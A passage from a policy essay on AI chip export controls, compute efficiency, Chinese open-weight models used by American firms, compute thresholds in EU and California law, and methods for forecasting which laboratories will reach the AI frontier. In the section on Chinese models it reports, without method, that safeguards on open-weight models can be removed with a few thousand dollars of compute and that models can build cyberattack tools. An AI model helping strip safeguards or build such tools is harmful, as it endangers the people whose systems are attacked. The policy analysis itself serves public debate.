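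Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Ren had an incentive to sound optimistic. By August 2026, James reported, Chinese-made chips had taken over the domestic market. This is weaker evidence of their quality than it looks, because Beijing was limiting imports of competing chips while demand for computing power was growing.

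The forecast that China will stay behind in chipmaking is better founded than the 1948 forecast about Soviet uranium, because outsiders can buy a Huawei chip and take it apart, while the analysts of 1948 relied on old surveys of ore they could not see. But it still assumes that a determined government will not find a way around a bottleneck, and it depends mostly on how long it takes to copy one machine.

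### Why efficiency helps leaders and followers

A shortage of chips leads to weaker models only if nothing else makes up for it, and better methods make up for some of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both chips and algorithms had improved. The paper also explains why such improvements do not automatically erase a leader's advantage.

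Pilz and his co-authors distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys better performance every year, which also helps the biggest spender. As a result, followers keep reaching old levels of performance while the leader moves on to new ones.

Suppose training efficiency rises sixfold a year. A leader trains each model with 100 units of compute, a follower with 10 and a small laboratory with 1. A dangerous ability appears in any model trained with at least the equivalent of 600 units at the starting efficiency. The table shows how many actual units that ability requires each year, and how many units at the starting efficiency each developer's compute is equivalent to.

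| Year | Units needed for the ability | Leader | Follower | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | **600** | 60 | 6 |
| 2 | 17 | 3,600 | 360 | 36 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 21,600 | **2,160** | 216 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 129,600 | 12,960 | **1,296** |

The leader gets the ability after one year, the follower after 2.3 years and the small laboratory after 3.6 years. The leader always has ten times as much compute as the follower.

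An export control reduces the follower's compute. Each halving adds about five months to the wait, however many chips the follower had before.

A control meant to deny a rival one particular ability, such as writing software that breaks into computers, can therefore only delay the rival, and the government has to decide how to use the delay. Pilz and his co-authors suggest that leaders could use it to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology, where a better model may not find a cure for what a slightly worse one designed.

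A control meant to preserve a lead can keep working as long as the leader has several times the follower's compute. The January 2026 cap on H200 sales fits this aim because it limits China to a proportion of American purchases. If both countries had only H200s, a cap at half of American purchases would preserve a lead of about five months. The actual lead is longer because American companies also buy newer chips.

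Pilz and his co-authors list several things that could change the result. If performance hits a ceiling, as it did years ago with recognising handwritten digits, the leader stops gaining and the followers catch up. A leader that keeps its methods secret stays further ahead than in the example, and companies now publish less than they used to. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. Followers can skip the training altogether if a company releases its model's weights or if the weights are stolen.

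### Chinese models inside American companies

Publishing a model's weights also affects who needs chips. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company had outages and stopped accepting new users, and CSIS thought the most likely reason was a shortage of computing capacity. But a company that publishes its weights does not have to serve its users, because they can run the model on their own chips.

American companies now use Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on these models, based partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Smalley (2026),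 in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three companies used them for customer support, coding and taking inventory.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States.

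The chairmen compare this with the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. The comparison is only partly fair. A model on an American server does not by itself send data to China, and a company that uses it for free does not fund its developer. But an open-weight model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because users can rename it, adapt it and build it into other products.

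The chairmen also write that, at least in cybersecurity, nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind". In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without help about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

The lag in this example was five months, so the six-month estimate was roughly right. The mistake was believing that a six-month lag was safe. According to the report, once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. A six-month lead protects a country only if, within those six months, the country fixes the flaws that such a model can find.

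The committees also argue that much of China's progress comes from American models, and that Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect their outputs. If so, a shortage of chips holds a follower back less than one would expect from the number of chips it has, because the leader has already done some of the work. This would be a reason to police access to American models as well as chips. The chairmen recommend penalties for this kind of copying and an effort to build American open-weight models.

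### Have the controls worked?

People who think the controls failed can point out that Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, yet Chinese models were still only four to eight months behind on most measures in 2026. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could buy legally, and the American government has since chosen to sell China better ones. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, goes further, arguing that the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to innovate.

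CSIS replies that every leading laboratory was already trying to save compute because it is expensive, so the restrictions did not create the motive. It adds that the controls should be judged against how far China would have got without them. Before 2022 Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones. Nvidia could not make enough chips for everybody, so each chip it sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer, usually an American one. This reply is good but cannot settle the matter, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

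Defenders of the controls often say the effects are delayed. Chips last for years, and a flaw in the first rules let Chinese companies stock up on them until October 2023. CSIS predicted in early 2025 that the largest effects were still to come, as American companies moved to clusters ten or a hundred times bigger.

The prediction can be tested roughly. CSIS quotes estimates from Epoch AI that algorithms improve threefold a year and that developers' compute grows 4.6 times a year. If the controls had frozen Chinese compute, a Chinese laboratory would improve threefold a year through algorithms alone, while an American one would improve by 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 times. The American laboratory would match the Chinese laboratory's yearly gain in ln 3 ÷ ln 13.8 = 0.42 years, or about five months. The lag would therefore grow by about seven months a year, or 21 months in the three years since October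 2023.

The lag has not grown nearly that much. Even if algorithms improve sixfold a year and American compute only doubles, a freeze in Chinese compute would have added ten months to the lag. So Chinese compute must have kept growing, or Chinese laboratories must have made up for the shortage in ways the calculation leaves out, such as distillation. Signs of a wider gap appeared in the autumn of 2026, when one estimate put Chinese models up to nine months behind. People who believe the controls have a delayed effect can cite these signs, but their case would be stronger if they had said in advance how large a lag to expect and by when.

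CSIS takes the more modest view that controls can "slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts but not stop them. The most direct evidence for a slowdown comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said that the restrictions meant Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that is a lag of five to nine months. Liang wants the restrictions lifted, so he may have exaggerated, but the range includes the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured. Kemp similarly thought that controls on centrifuges could delay a country but not be enough to stop it. This view fits the evidence best, but it is almost impossible to refute unless its proponents say how long the delay is.

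The most serious objection is that the controls may work for a few years and then leave the United States worse off. By cutting Chinese companies off from Nvidia, Washington gave Huawei customers it might not have won. Lowenhaupt thought that embargoes in the 1940s had similarly forced Soviet industry to make more kinds of goods for itself. Once Chinese chips are good enough, the United States loses both the sales and the power to restrict them. The best evidence for this is that Beijing left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, since a government desperate for chips would have let them in.

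But the Chinese government wanted China to make its own chips long before 2022, and its *Made in China 2025* plan dates from 2015. Beijing might also have been bargaining, or accepting a short-term loss to protect Huawei. The objection would be stronger if Chinese companies preferred Huawei's chips when they were free to choose, but they have rarely had that choice. The January 2026 decision to sell H200s was partly an attempt to keep Chinese companies as Nvidia customers, and Beijing's reaction suggests that it came too late or would never have worked.

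### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use compute thresholds because a developer knows before training how much compute it will use, and a regulator can check that figure against the developer's chips, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

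Most of the 2026 Claude models fall below California's compute threshold, going by the figure Kaplan gave on 4 December 2026. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes a further statement that many had used "considerably less", and notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training.

| Model | Operations in training | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
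| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) | About 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Yes for some | No |

DeepSeek, the newcomer that caused the most alarm, was below both thresholds. Grok 3 was above both, although it was hardly more capable than the next version of DeepSeek's V3. The number of training operations is a poor guide to a model's capability when developers differ so much in efficiency. Training on a stronger model's outputs makes the problem worse, because the new model's count does not include the computation that produced them.

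SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models were below this threshold, which leaves room for some above it, and a commenter on the forum post guessed that its largest models were. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a report with each new model, apply only to models above the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers.

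A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, by the end of 2026 a developer with 10²⁵ operations could train roughly what had needed 10²⁶ when the law was signed. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would only restore its original coverage, and it would need to fall tenfold again by early 2028. At the threefold rate that CSIS quotes, each tenfold fall would take 25 months.

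A lower threshold also covers smaller developers. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to Trump, raised this objection on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations used for leading models and would burden small companies while helping rich ones. Four days later, a disclosure by Anthropic showed that most of its own models used no more than a tenth of the operations he cited.

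His worry about small companies can be checked against DeepSeek's figures. At V3's efficiency and the same price of $2 an hour for each chip, larger runs would look like this:

| Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (V3) | 2.7 million | $5 million | 11 days |
| 10²⁵ | 8 million | $16 million | 34 days |
| 10²⁶ | 81 million | $161 million | 11 months |
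| 10²⁷ | 807 million | $1.6 billion | 9 years |

A well-funded start-up can afford $16 million, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover companies far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI unless the law also set a minimum company size, as Anthropic's proposal for large developers does. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Outsiders can't check this because the other companies keep their figures secret.

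The table also applies to export controls. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s could exceed the EU's compute threshold in about five weeks and California's in less than a year, if it used them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its H800s. Frontier-scale training is no longer out of reach for a company with that many chips, though it would have none left for experiments or for its users.

McCandlish says that rules should take into account what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows,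 which made R1 a reasoning model. Another drawback is that developers get loss and test results only after paying for training, whereas they can estimate compute beforehand.

Lower compute requirements also matter for proposed international agreements that would limit dangerous AI by monitoring large groups of chips. The forum post's author fears that developers could soon build dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods cut this to a third. By his estimate, a secret project would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it, or 10,000 chips running for most of a year.

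## Forecasting AI breakthroughs by labs nobody has named

An export control restricts the countries and companies that officials have listed. The next laboratory to match the leading ones may not be on anyone's list, just as DeepSeek was missing from the 2024 list of Chinese AI tigers. Many published AI forecasts leave such laboratories out or use one company to represent them all.

### What published forecasts assume about followers

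*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI comes to outperform people at every task during 2027. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading company in China, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, when China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute.

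The forecast of a six-month Chinese lag held up well, since most measurements in the spring and summer of 2026 fell between four and eight months. The forecast lead among the top American companies did not hold up. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026, and its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts that lead at zero to two months. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 headed Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. China had no lasting leader either, as Moonshot and Z.ai both overtook DeepSeek for a time.

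A forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI*, argues that such stories focus on a few leading players and ignore powerful models that anyone can download. This is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, in which an open-weight model matches one of OpenBrain's by early 2026, but the plot does depend on the companies it names.

Other forecasters made definite but opposing predictions about open models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that they would fade. A scorecard quoted in the forum discussion *How did Leo do* marks this as wrong because DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were only three to six months behind the frontier. The scorecard's author says readers contest this verdict more than any other. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured in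 *Prediction* how long open models had taken to catch up and forecast that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Measurements in the spring and summer of 2026 still put open models roughly four to eight months behind, so that date was probably too early.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters about AI results instead of companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best score any model would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent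 soon after the survey closed.

The experts had badly underestimated progress, though a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent meant solving five. Respondents to a different survey overestimated progress, expecting a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025 on a test of fixing software bugs, when the best was 81 percent. Either survey would have counted a newcomer's score without anyone having to guess the newcomer's name. But a government can't learn from such questions how soon other laboratories will follow.

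The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a rough test of whether naming the actor helps. Its writers make about ten forecasts a year and grade them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts, eight of which said that a particular company would achieve a research result. The three that came true were all about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had a strong track record. The other five failed or came only partly true, including a 2021 forecast that Anthropic, then a newcomer, would become a third centre of advanced AI research within a year. Anthropic did so later.

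By contrast, three forecasts were only that some Chinese laboratory or open-source developer would reach a certain level, and all three came true. Three is a very small sample, and a forecast that some laboratory will succeed is always at least as likely to come true as a forecast that a particular one will. The forecasters also grade their own predictions. Still, State of AI Report (2026) lists choosing "the right trend and the wrong protagonist" among its recurring mistakes.

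### How far the nuclear record carries over

A country has to decide to build a bomb, and analysts often went wrong by misjudging that decision, but an AI laboratory may acquire a dangerous ability without seeking it. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that reviewed *AI 2027* after a year, notes that the scenario's fictional model became a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later gained its hacking ability in a similar way, and found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Judging a laboratory's ability therefore matters more, and judging its intentions less, than it did with Canada or Japan.

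AI also has no test as decisive as the explosion at Semipalatinsk, which settled in a morning whether the Soviet Union had a bomb. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", and they have repeatedly traded places at the top since early 2025. Yet Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American. The Stanford report cites Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had a rating of 1,503 there and Alibaba 1,449, which means that users would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 58 percent of the time. Epoch AI instead combines many tests, including hard ones on which the gap is wider.

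Forecasters can thus dispute whether a newcomer has arrived at all, so any count of misses and false alarms in AI depends on the test for arrival. Gordin's complaint about vague forecasts of a Soviet bomb applies even more strongly here. State of AI Report's essay *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, for example, asked whether a Chinese laboratory could reach first place on a major ranking and hold it long enough to change opinion. But the forecast itself required only that a Chinese laboratory overtake American ones on such a ranking, so Kimi K3's first place for web design in July 2026 counted as a hit.

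Lags in AI last months, so the slow pace of past nuclear programmes is no reason to relax. Strategic warning gave governments years to negotiate with a would-be nuclear power, but in AI it may give them only one budget cycle. Shorter lags do help forecasters learn, because they find out within a year whether they were right, whereas American analysts in the 1950s were forecasting ten years ahead.

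AI developers also publish far more than weapons programmes did. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that DeepSeek shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had followed Chinese papers. They blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and researchers. Compared with nuclear forecasters, AI forecasters therefore have less trouble with secrecy, which hid the first Soviet reactor, and more with failing to read or connect available reports, as happened with Dimona. But the leading American companies now disclose little about their methods, so forecasters know less about them than about the companies behind them.

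A government building a bomb often has reasons to hide it, but a company usually gains by announcing a good model. Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000 percent between its stock market listing in January 2026 and late June, as its GLM-5.2 model drew attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. AI forecasters therefore need to worry less about concealment and more about exaggeration, and should prefer independent tests to a company's own. Investors may already be sceptical, since Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 percent on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

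The nuclear comparison is weakest here because anyone can copy a model's weights. Libya bought centrifuge equipment and could not make it work, but a company that downloads an open-weight model gets a working model. It needs chips to run the model, but it can often use someone else's. An analyst quoted in Scientific American says that publishing the weights lets a Chinese developer use computing capacity that hosting companies elsewhere have already built. State of AI Report has forecast that by the autumn of 2027 an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading laboratory's closed model. If that happened, the thief would no longer lag behind that model, whatever chips it had used for training.

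### Start with the event

A forecaster who takes these differences seriously can work in five steps:

1. Estimate the chance that anyone achieves the capability by a given date.
2. Divide that chance among named actors, and keep a share for actors nobody has named.
3. Estimate how long followers will take, as a range with probabilities.
4. List what would be visible if a laboratory were close.
5. Write the forecasts down and score them.

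The first step could have helped with a 2024 prediction in the State of AI Report, which said that strong research by Apple would speed the spread of AI assistants that run on people's devices. These assistants did spread faster, but the report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* credits small open-weight models and rival assistants instead. Under a deal made in January 2026, Google supplies the model behind Apple's assistant, Siri, for about $1 billion a year.

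Some forecasters already define events this way. Sentinel, a forecasting team, estimated a 73 percent chance that some Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index, the level of Anthropic's Fable 5, by March 2027. FutureSearch asks whether any open-weight model will lead for a quarter of the days in 2027, so a brief lead would not count.

A forecaster might divide the 73 percent by estimating which Chinese laboratory would get there first if any did: 25 percent for Moonshot, 25 percent for Z.ai, 20 percent for DeepSeek, 10 percent for Alibaba and 20 percent for all others combined. The chance that an unnamed laboratory gets there first is then 0.73 × 0.20, or about 15 percent.

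There is little evidence about how large the unnamed share should be. One of the three Chinese start-ups that had gone furthest by mid-2026, DeepSeek, was missing from the 2024 list of tigers. Under Laplace's rule, one in three gives a 40 percent chance that the next one is also missing. That is probably too high now, because DeepSeek's success led many people to watch Chinese laboratories more closely.

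Planners can prepare for a breakthrough without knowing which lab will make it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese model as capable as Mythos Preview and calls it Z.ai's GLM 6, but warns that the real one might come from any lab. In one scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours. In reality, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed the public release by about two weeks for security checks. A government that had prepared for the release of powerful open weights could have used its plan in either case.

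### How twenty small chances add up

Suppose twenty laboratories outside the leading group each have a 3 percent chance of matching the frontier within a year. If their chances are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, which leaves about a 46 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster who considered each laboratory separately would say "probably not" twenty times and be right about most or all of them, even though the chance of a surprise was almost even.

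Twenty is a plausible number of laboratories. At least a dozen Chinese institutions produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. The 3 percent chance for each is much harder to justify. At 1 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 18 percent, and at 5 percent it would be 64 percent. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent laboratory from a 5 percent one, so it is worth checking the combined figure against how often outsiders have succeeded.

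The laboratories' chances are not independent, because they read the same papers and need the same chips. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that somebody publishes a method that raises each laboratory's chance to 9 percent, and that without it each has only a 1 percent chance. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 3 percent (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1), but the chance that at least one succeeds is now

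0.25 × (1 − 0.91²⁰) + 0.75 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 35 percent

A chip shortage works similarly. Suppose there is an even chance of a shortage so bad that no outside laboratory can succeed, and that without such a shortage each laboratory has a 6 percent chance of success.

| What the laboratories share | At least one succeeds | Three or more succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 percent | 2 percent |
| A method that someone may publish | 35 percent | 7 percent |
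| A possible chip shortage | 35 percent | 6 percent |
| Everything, so all succeed or all fail | 3 percent | 3 percent |

The average number of successes is 0.6 in every row, but shared causes make it less likely that at least one newcomer succeeds and more likely that several succeed together. A government that prepares for one newcomer at a time may therefore be unprepared for the years when several succeed, which matter most.

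News about a shared cause should change the estimate for every laboratory. In the example, the chance of at least one success rises to 85 percent once somebody publishes the method. DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models in January 2025, so forecasters had reason to raise their estimates for every laboratory with a good base model. News about chips can lower the estimates. Nuño Sempere of Sentinel thinks that Chinese models will reach Fable 5's level if existing trends continue, but that a physical shortage of chips could stop them.

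### Forecast a range of lags

A ranking of laboratories shows who is ahead but not by how many months, and a single estimate of the lag leaves out the chance that it is much shorter. In April 2026 Sentinel's forecasters estimated when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Their average date was 15 December 2026, a lag of about eight months, with a 90 percent range from 17 May 2026 (just over one month) to 29 May 2028 (almost 26 months). The range extends further after the average date than before it because a follower can't arrive before the leader but can take years.

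Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) quotes results from a test by Anthropic's researchers on 100 tasks in which a model tries to take complete control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 never succeeded. If that counts as matching Mythos Preview, the event came about four months before the average forecast, well within the range; otherwise, the forecast remained open. A forecaster has to choose the test and passing score in advance to avoid a dispute over whether a model qualifies after it appears.

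Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. Using a single expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

### What would be visible if a laboratory were close

Bobby W. recommends that analysts work out in advance which signs would point to each possible future, and review them regularly with the officials they advise. For an AI laboratory, the signs could include a large purchase or rental of chips, papers on cheaper training, a model preview that performs well on independent tests, and a sudden stop in publication. DeepSeek showed the first three before January 2025.

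Each sign is moderately informative. If 80 percent of laboratories close to the frontier publish a notable paper on cheap training, and 20 percent of the others do, such a paper raises the chance that a laboratory is close to the frontier from 3 to 11 percent. A second sign of the same strength raises it to 33 percent if the two are independent. That is enough to justify a careful look, though the laboratory is still probably not close to the frontier.

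Signs are useful only if analysts know what a rival could do with its resources. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest asking scientists to work under a rival's constraints and build prototypes. In 2023 the American government could have asked a small team to train the best model it could on 2,000 chips with slowed connections between them. The Nth Country Experiment had tested bomb design in a similar way. The team would have needed to know how Chinese engineers worked. Otherwise, as Langan Riekhof and Lin warn, it would have made the choices its own members would make, not the rival's.

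### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

The State of AI Report never edits a forecast after publishing it. By its own grading, 48 percent of its forecasts came true, or 57 percent if a partial success counts as half. The AI Futures Project compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in its scenario, and estimated in early 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. This method lets a forecaster correct a whole timetable without discarding it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that recorded many people's forecasts for the same year, so the forecasts can be compared.

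Forecasters can score a prediction of how long a follower will take to catch up by splitting it into several yes-or-no questions. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that the follower catches up within three months, 40 percent within six and 80 percent within twelve. A second gives 2, 10 and 40 percent. The follower takes five months, so the answers are no, yes and yes. The first forecaster's average Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.14, and the second's is 0.39, so the first did much better. The first could have been lucky on a single event, so they need to compare scores across many capabilities.

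### Plans that survive a shorter lag

A government should check whether its plan would still work if other developers matched a leading AI model in half the time it expects. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix software flaws. In June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview was announced, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, according to Epoch AI. That was more than three and a half times the highest monthly number before the model's release. Z.ai's comparable open-weight model came out about five months after the announcement. If it had taken half as long, it would have come out in late June, during the rush of disclosures and probably before many users had installed the fixes.

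In that case, a plan to repair everything in five months would have failed, but one that protected hospitals, power grids and banks in the first ten weeks and left less important systems until later would still have achieved most of its purpose. If the lag had turned out to be longer than expected, the government would have lost little by starting with the most important systems.

Governments can also decide in advance what would make them change their controls. These triggers are only examples, and officials would have to choose their own numbers:

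| What happens | What the government reviews |
|---|---|
| Independent tests twice put the best Chinese model less than three months behind | Whether chip controls still preserve a useful lead, and whether to spend more on defence |
| Independent tests twice put it more than twelve months behind | Whether narrower controls would preserve enough of the lead |
| A laboratory on no watch list comes within six months of the frontier | The estimates for all outside laboratories, and the method it used |
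| No such laboratory appears for two years | Whether the share kept for unnamed laboratories is too large |

The triggers cover loosening controls as well as tightening them, because a government that only tightens its controls after a surprise will respond mostly to false alarms. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that reviews after a surprise should examine why officials had no plan, as well as why analysts gave no warning.

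### The objection that unknown rivals justify anything

Critics can object that nobody can disprove an allowance for unknown laboratories. If none appears, the forecaster can say that one is still hidden or about to succeed. The allowance also means that a company or government that wants to move faster always has a reason to do so. Fear of a German bomb gave the United States such a reason during the Second World War, although Germany had no serious programme. The leading AI companies also have a commercial interest in such fears. Anthropic, for example, describes two possible futures for 2028, one with a commanding democratic lead and one with China close behind, and uses them to argue for tighter limits on Chinese laboratories' access to chips and American models.

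The objection applies to an allowance for unnamed labs that has no number or deadline, but scoring can test one that has both. Suppose a forecaster says every year that there is a 46 percent chance that some lab outside a published list will match the frontier. If she is right, the chance of five years passing without such a lab appearing is about 5 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent a year, it is 59 percent. After five years without one, she should therefore cut her estimate sharply. Five years is a long time in AI, but she can learn sooner by making separate forecasts for hacking, mathematics and other abilities. These forecasts may not be independent, because one breakthrough may affect them all.

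Stating a forecast's limits also exposes exaggeration. Someone who claims a 90 percent chance that at least one of twenty independent laboratories will succeed must believe that their average chance is about 11 percent, and can be asked to defend that number. The forecast should expire on a fixed date, so that officials cannot keep citing it after the evidence has changed.

Whether to race is a separate decision. If nobody knows which laboratory will follow, beating one named rival provides less safety than it seems to, because another laboratory may make the same breakthrough a few months later. A government that still decided it had to stay ahead of everyone would have to show that a few extra months were worth the risks of moving faster, including the risk that followers would copy what it built.
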